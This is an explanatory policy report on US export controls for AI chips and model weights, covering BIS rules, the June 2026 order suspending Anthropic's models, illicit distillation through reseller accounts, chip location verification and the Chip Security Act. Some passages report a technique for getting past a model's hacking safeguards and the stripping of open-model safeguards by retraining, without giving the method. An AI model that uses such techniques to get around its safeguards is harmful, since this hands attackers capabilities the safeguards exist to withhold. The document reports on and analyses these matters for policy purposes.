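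The security condition came from the list of duties for vetted data centres. According to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025), any site abroad that stored controlled weights under the licence exception had to meet the list's "baseline security obligations", which made up three of its 19 paragraphs. Companies had until 15 January 2026 to comply, eight months longer than for the rest of the rule. BIS had abandoned enforcement by then, so the duties were never properly tested. Guards and windowless rooms protect weights less well than chips, because weights can be stolen remotely.

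BIS also claimed authority over models made abroad. It treated a data centre as a factory and the weights as its product, so if the chips were subject to the EAR, the weights were too. An Emirati developer that trained a large closed model on Nvidia chips in Abu Dhabi would have needed an American licence to send the weights to its own office in Riyadh, even if no American had worked on the model. It would still have needed one if it had finished the training on other hardware. A French developer could have used the exception for the trusted group instead of applying for a licence.

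A Singaporean company could also set up an American subsidiary, rent chips in Texas, train a model there and send the weights home. BIS told cloud companies to treat such a customer as a warning sign and ask whether it planned to export the model, since they might otherwise be helping it break the law.

BIS exempted published weights. It judged that for the time being their benefits to small companies and independent safety researchers outweighed the risks, and it knew of no published model above the threshold. It also exempted any closed model less capable than the best published one, because nobody has a reason to steal a model worse than one they can download. The wording did not limit this comparison to models from American publishers, so each time a Chinese developer published a stronger model, BIS would have had to stop controlling the American closed models it surpassed.

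### What remains since November 2026

The November 2026 rule removed 4E091, the control list entry for closed model weights, and so ended the claim over foreign-made weights. Morrison Foerster points out that BIS kept two other parts of the Diffusion Rule, the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for chips and a licence exception for companies that make chips or store them before delivery. Neither covers weights. If an American developer wants to sell a copy of a closed model to a company in Kuala Lumpur, the control list no longer has an entry for the model's weights.

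The gap may matter less than it seems, because a developer's weights are among its most valuable possessions and it has a strong commercial reason to guard them, while a server distributor makes money on each sale wherever the server ends up. But commercial reasons alone may not lead a developer to invest in enough security to keep out a foreign intelligence service, and nothing on the list now requires that level of security abroad.

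BIS still has its general restrictions on certain users, such as Chinese military intelligence. It can also impose a licence requirement on a single company with immediate effect by sending it an "is informed" letter. The Commerce Department used such a letter in June, in a case that involved access to models as well as their weights.

### The order of 12 June 2026

Most customers use a model without having a copy of its weights. They use the developer's app or connect their own software through an application programming interface (API), and the developer's servers send back the answers. BIS left both routes open in the Diffusion Rule and saw this as an advantage because people abroad could use the best models while the weights stayed somewhere safe. With either route, the developer can keep records, refuse dangerous requests and close accounts.

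On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department took a very different approach to Anthropic's two most advanced models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the order required Anthropic to get a licence before any export, reexport or in-country transfer of either model to any foreign person, regardless of country or type of user. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, whom the Diffusion Rule had exempted.

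American citizens and permanent residents could in principle have kept using the models. But the order took effect immediately, and Anthropic later wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". Within hours, Anthropic had switched off both models for everyone.

The dispute concerned a way around Fable 5's safeguards against hacking. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, sets out both sides. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead AI adviser, said that the technique made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had seen only a narrow technique, which found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find.

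The letter relied on two powers. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An expert cited in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report, said the department had never used this power before. The other, in the EAR, covers military-intelligence users in particular countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown says a worldwide requirement on these grounds is unprecedented.

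Officials did have a practical reason to go that far. If a developer cannot tell who its users are, a Chinese user can get around an order limited to Chinese users by claiming to be German. But this reasoning would justify cutting off every ally whenever a model seems dangerous, and the department had not given Anthropic time to introduce identity checks.

The department lifted the controls in stages. On 26 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, allowed a list of "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5, according to Tech Policy Press. He withdrew the controls on 30 June, and access returned on 1 July. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious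 activity. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls. In July the head of BIS told a House committee that the order had not gone through a review by other agencies and had not needed one, S&P Global (2026) reported.

OpenAI had also limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners in late June, at the government's request. Earlier that month, a presidential order had set up a voluntary framework for showing new models to the government before release. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the action against Anthropic turned the framework into licensing that is voluntary "in name only". As of mid-October, the administration had not published the framework. Conner (2026) writes in *The Many Open Questions* that it is still unclear, among other things, which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models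 with foreign governments. An allied government that wants to test an American model before its hospitals or banks adopt it therefore has no public rule to consult.

### Is an answer an export?

Rozenshtein separates three things the government might claim to control. Weights are the easiest to justify controlling because they are the technology itself, but they stay on the developer's servers when a customer uses an API. Control over individual answers is arguable, since the EAR define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and detailed instructions for a cyber weapon might qualify. A ban on all access is the hardest to defend because most answers contain no such information.

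Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the government's likely reply that giving access to a model amounts to handing it over, because users can copy its abilities by asking enough questions. The essay draws a close parallel with ordinary software, where a skilled person can work backwards from a finished program to something like its source code, yet the EAR do not treat giving the program to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The order also contradicted BIS's own opinions on remote access, which date back to 2009.

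An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded the department's powers. The department withdrew the order a week later, which restored access but left the legal question unresolved. The Remote Access Security Act would strengthen the government's position if the Senate passed it, though BIS would still have to say which models it meant to control.

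### Limits that developers set themselves

Developers were restricting foreign access long before June. OpenAI and Anthropic each list the countries where they offer their services, and China is on neither list. A Chinese company can get around these limits by opening an account through a subsidiary in Singapore, just as it can use a foreign subsidiary to get around a destination control on chips. In September 2025 Anthropic changed its terms to prevent this. It now refuses any company that is more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in a country it does not serve, wherever the customer operates. Anthropic argued that Chinese law could force such companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services.

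Anthropic's ownership rule is similar to the buyer control that BIS introduced for chips in 2023, but it is based on shares of ownership, while the BIS control is based on the location of a company's headquarters and ultimate parent. The two tests can produce different results. A company run from Hangzhou but owned mostly by American funds would need a licence for chips, and Anthropic would have to refuse it because of its location rather than its shareholders.

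A developer can restrict access to its models without a statute or a definition of "export", and it can change its terms overnight. But a Malaysian company that loses its account because its majority shareholder is Chinese has no licensing office to apply to, even if its business is innocent.

Resellers are the weak point in controlling access to models, as they are with chips. Someone in a permitted country opens accounts and sells access to people in China. In February 2026, OpenAI told a House committee that people linked to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had accessed OpenAI's models through intermediaries that hid where the requests came from. Anthropic reported the same month that one reselling network had run more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

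### Copying a model through its answers

Some of this access is used for distillation, in which a developer sends a strong model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but American developers object when rivals distill theirs without permission. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs that DeepSeek had done this. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

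That is fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach in a few weeks. If the work was spread evenly, no single account would have looked odd. The developer has to look for patterns across accounts, such as thousands of customers asking similar questions or paying in the same way.

These figures come from the accusers, who compete with the companies they name. It is also unclear how much the copying helped. A distilled model picks up some of the original's abilities without its weights. Distillation lets a company do more with scarce chips, but the company still needs chips for training and a decent model to start from. Classification 4E091 would have been poorly suited to distillation, because BIS counted the operations used in training but not those used to prepare the training data. A developer could apparently have stayed below 10^26 operations by having someone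 else's larger model do the computationally intensive work.

The accusations have already affected policy. By July 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was warning that "open source is not open season on American IP", quoted in Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026). Some officials suggested restricting Chinese open models in retaliation, and Tech Policy Press describes an industry campaign against the idea.

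### Do open Chinese models make the limits pointless?

The strongest open-weight models now come from China, so a company that cannot get an American model can download a good Chinese one for free. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that nobody can recall weights after publication, and that users can get around the built-in safeguards with further training. An article in Lawfare calls it a fallacy that the United States stays ahead by denying its models to rivals. If that is right, the limits lose American companies customers while denying China very little.

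The reply is that the open models trail the best closed ones by some months. How much this delay helps depends on the danger. It helps a good deal in computer security, because the first developer to build a model that is good at finding flaws can let defenders use it before attackers have anything similar. Anthropic initially held Mythos back from wide release because of its hacking abilities. By the time an open model catches up, defenders may have repaired many of the flaws it could find. Instructions for making a pathogen don't go out of date in this way, so a delay of a few months helps much less.

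Truth on the Market, which opposes restrictions on open models, argues that free substitutes pose little threat while customers keep paying for the most advanced models. But customers pay because they find the lead useful, and an army presumably would too.

So the limits still have some value, but less as the gap narrows. They may also help to preserve the gap, if distillation is one of the ways Chinese developers keep up.

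Washington could try to stop American developers from publishing strong models, but it would face legal obstacles. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) finds that recent rulings leave only a narrow path for such regulation, and *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers it unsettled whether weights count as speech. Such restrictions would also leave Chinese models available, and Just Security argues that governments, universities and start-ups around the world would build on those instead.

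### What carries over from chips

The ownership test for chips can apply to model weights almost unchanged, because a model developer can ask a customer the same questions about its parent company as a chip seller can. Security conditions can also apply, provided that officials inspect the site and its network before the weights arrive. Licensing the first transfer should be easier than with chips, since only a few companies hold the most advanced closed weights and none wants to lose them.

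Most of the controls that follow a chip after its sale fail for model weights, because weights can be copied. A cap of 50,000 copies per country would be pointless, since one copy is enough. An inventory would not reveal that a thief had copied the weights, and the rules on reexports only suit items that are in one place at a time. BIS could again claim jurisdiction over weights made abroad, but it would rarely learn that, for example, an Emirati developer had sent a file to Riyadh.

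Access over a network is more like renting chips. The provider can measure use, check who its heaviest customers are and cut them off, so a rule could require identity checks only above a certain volume of use. Without such checks, Anthropic could comply with the June order only by shutting out every user, including the Americans the order did not cover.

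## Can anyone check where the chips are after they are sold?

Unlike a set of model weights, a chip is in one place at a time and has a serial number, so in principle someone can find and physically inspect it. US inspectors, sellers, auditors and foreign customs officers all do some of this checking. A chip can also transmit evidence of its location over a network, and Congress may soon require exporters to use that method or a similar one.

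### Inspectors from Washington

BIS calls its visits to foreign buyers end-use checks. It may send an official before granting a licence, to find out whether the company is real and could plausibly use the goods, or after delivery, to see whether the goods are still there. BIS keeps export control officers in a small number of countries, including the UAE. The host government has to cooperate, because American officials have no right to enter a company's building abroad. If BIS can't complete a check, it can put the company on its Unverified List, which bars sellers from using licence exceptions to supply it.

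BIS has a modest budget for these checks. Grunewald and Fist put its total budget in mid-2025 at $191 million and its enforcement budget at about $55 million a year, which covers every kind of controlled item in every country. They estimate that three smuggling operations described in the press together made about $140 million in profit. The White House asked for $313 million for BIS in 2026, an increase of 64 per cent.

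There is no clear public count of how many end-use checks in 2025 and 2026 concerned AI servers. A count could also mislead, because a visit to an office with one server and a visit to a hall with 10,000 chips are each one check. Inspectors can also miss problems. Prosecutors say the Super Micro defendants prepared for an inspection in December 2025 by moving serial-number stickers onto dummy servers.

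Informers cost less than inspectors and often know more. Singapore's investigation began with an anonymous tip-off, and a warehouse worker who repacks servers into unmarked boxes knows something that officials won't find in the paperwork. In May 2026 the Senate unanimously passed a bill for a whistleblower reward programme at BIS, according to the Office of Senator Warner's *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026). Grunewald and Fist had recommended one modelled on the programme of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, which has paid informers more than $2.2 billion since 2011. Informers receive 10 to 30 per cent of the penalty, so their tips helped to bring in roughly $7 billion to $22 billion. A reward might work less well for chips, because many potential informers live in South-East Asia and may never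 hear of it.

### What a seller can find out

US rules expect sellers to know their customers, but in a long supply chain each seller knows only the next company. Only the last honest company in the chain deals with the smuggler's front company, so a longer chain doesn't add more checks on the smuggler. That last company is often a small distributor with few compliance staff.

The evidence a seller collects also tends to come from the customer, and a front company has more trouble faking evidence held by somebody else. A server with eight H100s draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so the 2,400 chips that a Malaysian broker helped to buy would need about 3 megawatts, plus cooling. An electricity company can say whether a site has a connection of that size and whether anyone is using it. Checking this would not have stopped a buyer who ran the machines for a month and then shipped them, but it would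 have made the deception slower and more expensive.

Nvidia now reportedly asks neoclouds, newer cloud companies that mostly rent out AI chips, to list their customers and how much computing power each one needs before it allocates them any chips. Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, relays this from The Information and adds that Nvidia can take chips back if a data centre runs late. Chips waiting in a warehouse for an unfinished building are easy to divert, so taking them back may help even if Nvidia mainly wants its chips in use. Nvidia can insist on such terms because demand exceeds supply, and it would have less power over its customers in a glut.

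Grunewald and Fist suggest that BIS should also require a notification whenever a controlled chip is exported, reexported or sold to a new owner. BIS could then follow a chip through a series of sales that no single seller can see in full. A smuggler would not report the final sale, but BIS could still identify the last reported owner from the earlier notifications.

### Auditing the racks

An audit compares the chips on site with the chips delivered, as Nvidia did when it could find only 86,000 of Megaspeed's 136,000. The auditor doesn't have to look at every chip. Suppose a tenth of a data centre's chips are missing, and the auditor picks serial numbers at random from the delivery records. The chance that all of the first *n* chips are present is about 0.9^*n*, and

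0.9^44 ≈ 0.01

so asking to see just 44 chips gives a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one gap. That is true whether the site should hold 10,000 chips or 100,000. If only 1 per cent were missing, the auditor would need to see about 460.

An audit works only if the auditor chooses which serial numbers to check, arrives with little warning and can tell a chip from a dummy. Many modern AI chips contain a secret cryptographic key that helps with telling them apart. The auditor gives the chip a random number, and the chip uses its key to produce a signature. Only that chip could have made the signature, so a dummy labelled with the right serial number would fail the test.

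An audit can confirm where chips are only on the day it is done, and the Malaysian broker's chips stayed in their rented data centre for only weeks. Auditors would have to return repeatedly, at unpredictable times, to hundreds of sites.

### Malaysia's permits

Host governments have powers that American inspectors lack. They can search a container, demand customs records and prosecute a local company under local law. Since July 2025 Malaysia has required a permit to export or transship high-end American AI chips. (Transshipment means moving goods through a country on their way somewhere else.)

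The permit requirement makes an unpermitted shipment an offence in Malaysia, regardless of American law. Singapore's prosecutors, by contrast, have had to base their server cases on false statements made to suppliers. But smugglers who mislabel servers, for example as tea, will not apply for permits, and customs officers can open only a small share of the boxes that pass through a busy port.

The trade figures show little sign that the permits have stopped the diversion of chips to China. SemiAnalysis found that the average value of the servers China imported from Malaysia rose sharply in 2026, after the permit requirement took effect, although legally licensed H200s could explain part of the rise. Sixteen months after Malaysia introduced the permits, BIS still judged the risk of diversion through Malaysia high enough to require American licences as well. It would help if Malaysian customs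 compared its permits with China's import declarations, shipment by shipment.

### How a chip can show roughly where it is

Location verification is a way of checking without a visit. It relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light.

1. The chip's maker puts a secret key in each chip and keeps a record of the matching public key, which can check the chip's signatures but can't produce them.
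2. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a fresh random number and starts a clock.
3. The chip signs the number and sends it back.
4. The server stops the clock and checks the signature. The number was new, so nobody could have prepared the answer in advance.
5. The server works out the greatest distance the signal could have covered in that time.

The calculation is

greatest distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

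Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. If the chip's answer comes back after 10 milliseconds, the signal had at most 5 milliseconds to travel each way, so the chip is within about 1,000 km of the server. It is probably much closer, because cables take detours and network equipment adds delays. The measured time also includes the time the chip takes to sign the number, and each extra millisecond adds 100 km to the limit.

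A smuggler can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but can't make it seem nearer than the signal speed allows. Suppose a server in Singapore checks a chip that is meant to be in a data centre in Johor, in southern Malaysia. Hainan, China's southernmost province, is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, so a reply from there would take about 20 milliseconds through fibre. A reply within 10 milliseconds therefore shows that the chip is not in mainland China. A very determined smuggler might build a radio link, which would carry signals at about 300 km per millisecond, but a chip that replied within 10 milliseconds would still have to be within 1,500 km of Singapore.

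The same delay is weaker evidence in other places. Part of the Chinese province of Yunnan is about 830 km from Bangkok, so a chip that responds to a Bangkok server in 10 milliseconds could be in Thailand or in China. To rule out China, the limit would have to be about 8 milliseconds, or 5.5 if the signal might travel by radio. For Taiwan, where the strait is about 130 km wide at its narrowest, it would have to be close to 1 millisecond. Using several servers in different places helps, because the chip must lie inside the circle around each of them.

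### What the reply leaves open

A quick reply doesn't show which building the chip is in, or even which country. The 1,000 km circle around Singapore includes all of peninsular Malaysia and much of Indonesia, so the method is better at showing that a chip isn't in China than that it is still at the site named on a licence. It also doesn't show who is using the chip, so 5,000 chips in Johor rented to a Chinese company would pass every test.

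A slow or missing reply is harder to interpret. The chip may be in Shenzhen, or it may be broken, switched off or behind a faulty connection. If 1 per cent of 100,000 chips in legitimate use failed to reply one day, somebody would have to account for 1,000 chips, as many as in a smuggled shipment of 125 servers. A sensible scheme would give owners time to fix the fault, then send an auditor if the chip still did not reply.

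The method also fails if someone extracts a chip's secret key, because a computer in Malaysia could then respond in place of a chip in China. Extracting keys by opening chips one by one in a laboratory would be slow and costly. A software flaw that exposed the keys of a whole generation of chips would be a much bigger problem.

Even a perfect system would only detect diversion, not prevent it, because a chip that stops responding to location checks can still train models. But investigators would learn which serial number disappeared, and so who bought the chip and who sold it. Being identified should worry a cloud company that wants more chips, but a shell company that plans to vanish after one order has much less to lose.

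### Nvidia's own software

Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence in 2025 as an optional tool. On 30 November 2026, eleven days after the new BIS rule took effect, Nvidia said it would require the tool for neoclouds outside the United States and would continue its own checks at customers' sites. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) describes a small program on the customer's servers that records the condition and identity of the chips, then combines this with communication delays and other measurements to estimate where they are. Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026) reports that the tool is free, is available as open-source software, and can verify a chip's integrity cryptographically. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that cloud providers in the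 region must join the monitoring programme to become official partners.

Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, but Megaspeed alone imported at least 136,000. The new requirement will raise that number, and it targets the type of company that Grunewald and Fist considered the best cover for smuggling. But it doesn't apply to other kinds of buyer, and chips already in China are unlikely to run the program.

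Those 100,000 chips are not a test of the system against smugglers, either. Nvidia has published no figures on how accurate the location estimates are or how often the software raises a false alarm. A proper test would send some chips to a location unknown to the people running the software, have engineers try to disguise where the chips are, and count how many the software caught.

Nvidia is willing to use its own software, but that does not mean it wants Congress to mandate such software. It has argued against building back doors (secret ways into a chip) or kill switches (ways to disable it remotely) into its products, because hackers could find and use them. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the Chip Security Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsors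 the bill, says Nvidia's technical staff privately told him otherwise. In an MIT Technology Review interview summarised in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), he recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this." They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine. Still, Nvidia could hardly require Fleet Intelligence if estimating a chip's location were infeasible, though the reliability of those estimates when a chip's owner is trying to cheat does seem "untested".

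### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga, both Republicans, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors unsealed the Super Micro indictment, as Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported. The vote was 42 to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025).

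Within a year of enactment, the committee's text would have the commerce secretary require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip exported, reexported or transferred within a foreign country. The department could choose location signals, inspections or a company's signed statement, so the bill would not necessarily require location tracking, though people often call it a location-tracking bill. A July 2025 draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), already included audits and periodic certifications among the options. If the department chose signed statements, the law would add little, since smugglers usually rely on false statements.

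In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal expertise, finds further weaknesses in the committee's text. The audits need only be "periodic", so operators might know when to expect one. The deadline for the basic mechanisms has moved from 180 days in the original bill to a year. The department would have two years to assess stronger mechanisms and another two to require them if it chose to, so they might not arrive until about 2030. Exporters would have to report chips that fail a check or show signs of tampering, but a register of every exported chip's location and user would be optional. Rehman wants the register to be compulsory, and the case for that is strong, because audits and location checks both depend on knowing where each chip should be.

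The bill is now close to passing as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In June 2026 Huizenga proposed adding a version that begins with an assessment of possible mechanisms (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*). The following month the Office of Senator Banks' *Tech* (2026) carried a report that the Senate's defence bill would probably include the measure and two others on chips and chipmaking equipment. On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the three bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, says Scott's was the last approval the negotiators needed. As of 5 December both chambers still had to vote on the final package, and the president had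 to sign it.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that compulsory location features could give attackers a way into the systems the chips run, in allied countries as well as the United States. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, replies that location checks based on delay protect privacy and don't let governments spy on users.

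The security risk depends on the design. A function that signs a random number reveals the chip's identity and rough distance, and a data centre can pass the messages through a single guarded gateway. A function that lets an outsider switch chips off is far more dangerous, because an attacker who gained control of it could shut down a hospital's or a bank's computers. The Chip Security Act as drafted doesn't require an off switch. Foster plans a bill in 2027 under which advanced chips would need a licence to operate, verified before they could connect. The security objection to that bill would be much stronger.

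### Checking chips or licensing countries?

Supporters of the Chip Security Act have always presented it as an alternative to wider licensing. The original text, the Office of Representative Huizenga's *Chip Security Act* (2025), said that better detection could allow "increased flexibility in export controls" and larger shipments to more partners. *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* reports supporters' argument that companies could then sell to Malaysia or Indonesia without fear that the chips would be passed on to China.

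On the available figures, checking where chips are looks cheaper than the November 2026 rule. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO, 2026), which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, expected the Chip Security Act to require about $12 million of federal spending over its first few years. It expected companies' costs to fall below the legal threshold for a major mandate, a little over $200 million a year. SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of business delayed or cancelled after the November 2026 rule. The comparison is rough, because not all of the delayed business is lost, some of the total presumably involved the Chinese customers whom BIS meant to cut off, and the CBO could not know which mechanism the department would choose.

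| Method | What it covers | What can escape it |
|---|---|---|
| End-use checks | Any foreign site that the host government lets BIS visit | Sites that nobody visits, and staged inspections |
| Location checks on new exports | Covered chips sent to any foreign country | Chips already installed abroad, stolen keys, remote access |
| Licences for five countries | Nearly all new advanced chips going there, before they arrive | Buyers elsewhere, companies with American parents, diversion after approval |

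Officials can use licensing to stop a sale, whereas location checks alert them to a diversion after it has happened. Licensing is also available now, while the bill would give the commerce secretary up to a year after enactment to make location checks mandatory. But a convincing front company can give a licence officer much the same false documents it gave the seller. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out that BIS has not established how much of the problem requires new licences rather than better enforcement of the old controls.

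The two methods work better together. Grunewald and Fist note that BIS could make regular proof of location a condition of a licence without waiting for Congress. Senator Cotton proposed a similar trial in Malaysia in a letter to the commerce secretary dated 30 October 2025 (Office of Senator Cotton, 2025). He credited Malaysian officials with starting to crack down on diversion and asked the Commerce Department to help them. He wanted the department to work with willing companies on software-based checks for chips sent to Malaysia, and suggested faster customs clearance for shipments that had them. He also proposed American help in finding out who really owns new data-centre companies there. The department has published no results from such a trial.

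Malaysia would be a good place for one because it has many new data centres and a known diversion problem, and it is far enough from China for the arithmetic to work. Sellers there also have a reason to take part. Customers of International Computer Concepts, an American server company with a hub in Malaysia, had already passed its background checks and now face another layer of compliance. Its head of sales, Richard Rudometkin, told Martin that he supports weeding out smugglers but worries about "vilifying an entire region". He said the company would promise to use Fleet Intelligence if that would help those customers get their licences.

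## Why should third countries accept rules made in Washington?

Inspections, customs searches and prosecutions abroad depend on the host government, so whether third countries see the US rules as legitimate matters for enforcement as well as fairness.

### What international law allows

Under international law, a state may not send inspectors or police into another country without permission. It has more freedom to make rules about what people do there, but other governments expect it to have a recognised connection with the conduct. For chips, the relevant connections are territory, nationality and security.

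A state can regulate what happens on its own territory, so the United States can stop a shipment from California for almost any reason. Many lawyers extend this principle to acts abroad that have direct and substantial effects at home, though they disagree about how direct the effects must be.

A state can also regulate its own nationals abroad. Nvidia is American, so the US can tell it whom to supply even when TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan. A Malaysian distributor is not a US national, and on the usual view a Malaysian company with an American parent isn't either, because a company normally has the nationality of the country where it is registered. The International Court of Justice took that approach in the *Barcelona Traction* case in 1970.

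Finally, a state can act against foreign conduct that threatens its security, such as forging its currency or plotting against it. BIS's reasons for the chip controls fit this principle best, since it argues the chips help China develop weapons and conduct cyber-espionage. But many steps separate a chip's resale in Kuala Lumpur from a weapon, and if such a remote threat is enough, almost any government could regulate almost any trade.

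Suppose a German company sells a used H100 to a broker in Shenzhen. The seller and the sale are both in Germany and the chip came from Taiwan, so the US would have to justify controlling the sale by its own security or by the sale's effects in the United States. In practice, American rules apply to the chip itself, wherever it is, and this is what is disputed. In 1982 the European Community told the US that "goods and technology do not have any nationality". The foreign direct product rule goes further than ordinary reexport controls because it can cover a chip that has never been in the United States.

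The usual reply is that a seller may set terms. A landlord can forbid subletting, and a tenant who dislikes the condition can live elsewhere. Governments routinely attach such conditions to weapons sales. In 2022 Switzerland refused to let Germany pass Swiss-made ammunition on to Ukraine. Germany was unhappy but complied, because it had promised not to reexport the ammunition without Swiss consent.

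This argument is a good defence of terms that the buyer accepted at the time of sale. It is weaker for someone who bought a chip third-hand and promised nothing, and weaker still when the terms change after the sale, as they did in November 2026 for data centres that already had their chips. Buyers also cannot easily go elsewhere, because Nvidia dominates the market.

One test of the principle is whether Washington would accept it from Beijing, and in 2025 it did not. That October, China announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export certain products made abroad if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of their value. American officials denounced this as a power grab, and China suspended the measure the following month. The legal idea was much the same as the American one, though the threshold was far lower than those the United States usually applies.

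Legal objections don't stop the US from deciding who can buy its exports. BIS's main threat against foreign companies is to refuse them future exports, which it can do from within the US. A legal objection therefore rarely protects a company from American penalties, but it gives the company's government a reason not to help impose them.

### CoCom: controls that allies agreed

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated their controls through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, which began work in Paris around the start of 1950. It eventually had 17 members, including Japan, Australia and most of NATO. CoCom had no treaty, but its members agreed on lists of weapons, nuclear items and sensitive industrial goods, and each enforced them under its own law. A member that wanted to sell a tightly restricted item to the Soviet bloc generally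 needed the others' consent, so any one of them could block the sale.

This largely avoided the jurisdiction problem. When Japan stopped a Japanese machine from leaving Japan, nobody could complain that the United States was regulating Japan. But the governments had to compromise, because the Europeans wanted shorter control lists than the Americans and argued for years over particular goods.

Agreeing to controls also didn't guarantee that a country would enforce them. Between 1982 and 1984 the Japanese company Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union large milling machines, with Norwegian control equipment, that could make quieter submarine propellers. After the sales came to light in 1987, Japan tightened its law and the US Congress imposed trade penalties on the companies involved.

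Soviet buyers could get around CoCom's controls by ordering through neutral countries. In the 1980s the US offered easier licensing to non-members that adopted comparable controls. Austria, Finland and Switzerland were among those that cooperated, enforcing their own rules in exchange for easier licensing. The US makes no such general offer today that Malaysia could take up, although the UAE has negotiated a version for itself.

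### The pipeline that allies refused to stop

In December 1981, after Poland's communist government imposed martial law, President Reagan banned exports of American oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. The ban threatened a pipeline meant to carry Siberian gas to western Europe. In June 1982 Reagan extended it to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign companies that used American technology under licence. Firms in Britain, France, Italy and West Germany had already signed contracts to supply equipment for the pipeline.

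Their governments rejected this. Britain used a 1980 law to forbid several companies from complying, and France ordered Dresser France, a subsidiary of a Texan company, to deliver its compressors. The US responded by restricting several European firms' access to American oil and gas goods.

That September, a Dutch court tested the legal argument. Sensor, a Dutch subsidiary of an American company, had refused to deliver seismic instruments to a French buyer because they were going to the Soviet Union. The court found that Sensor was Dutch because it was registered in the Netherlands. It also rejected the security justification. It could not see how a non-American company's sale of non-American goods could have direct effects in the US, and it ordered Sensor to deliver the instruments.

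Reagan lifted the pipeline sanctions in November 1982, after talks about a common approach to trade with the Soviet bloc, and the companies finished the pipeline. The Europeans had refused to comply because they wanted the gas, their companies had signed the contracts before the rule changed, and the United States was still selling grain to the Soviet Union. Margaret Thatcher, usually a close ally of Reagan's, objected particularly to breaking existing contracts.

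The dispute is a poor guide to what Malaysia or Thailand could do now, because European factories could make much of the equipment, while no South-East Asian country can make a substitute for an Nvidia chip. It is more useful as a guide to what angers governments: retroactive terms, a purpose they don't share, and a country that imposes controls but keeps trading with the target itself.

### Pressure on Russia's neighbours

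After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, more than 30 governments adopted similar export controls. BIS extended its foreign direct product rules to goods for Russia, but exempted companies in countries that had introduced comparable controls, so most allies could apply their own law.

Goods soon began to reach Russia through other countries. The European Union's exports to Kyrgyzstan grew roughly tenfold between 2021 and 2023, far more than Kyrgyzstan's small economy could plausibly use. Western governments drew up a common list of the about 50 types of goods that mattered most to Russian weapons, and sent envoys to ask governments along the routes to stop the shipments.

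The Kyiv School of Economics estimated that Russia imported about $8.8 billion worth of these battlefield goods in the first ten months of 2023, only 10 per cent less than before the sanctions. In December 2023 President Biden then threatened to cut foreign banks off from the American financial system if they handled payments for Russia's military industry. In the first quarter of 2024 Turkey's exports to Russia were about a third lower than a year earlier. That figure covers all goods, so the banks were evidently turning away much lawful business too.

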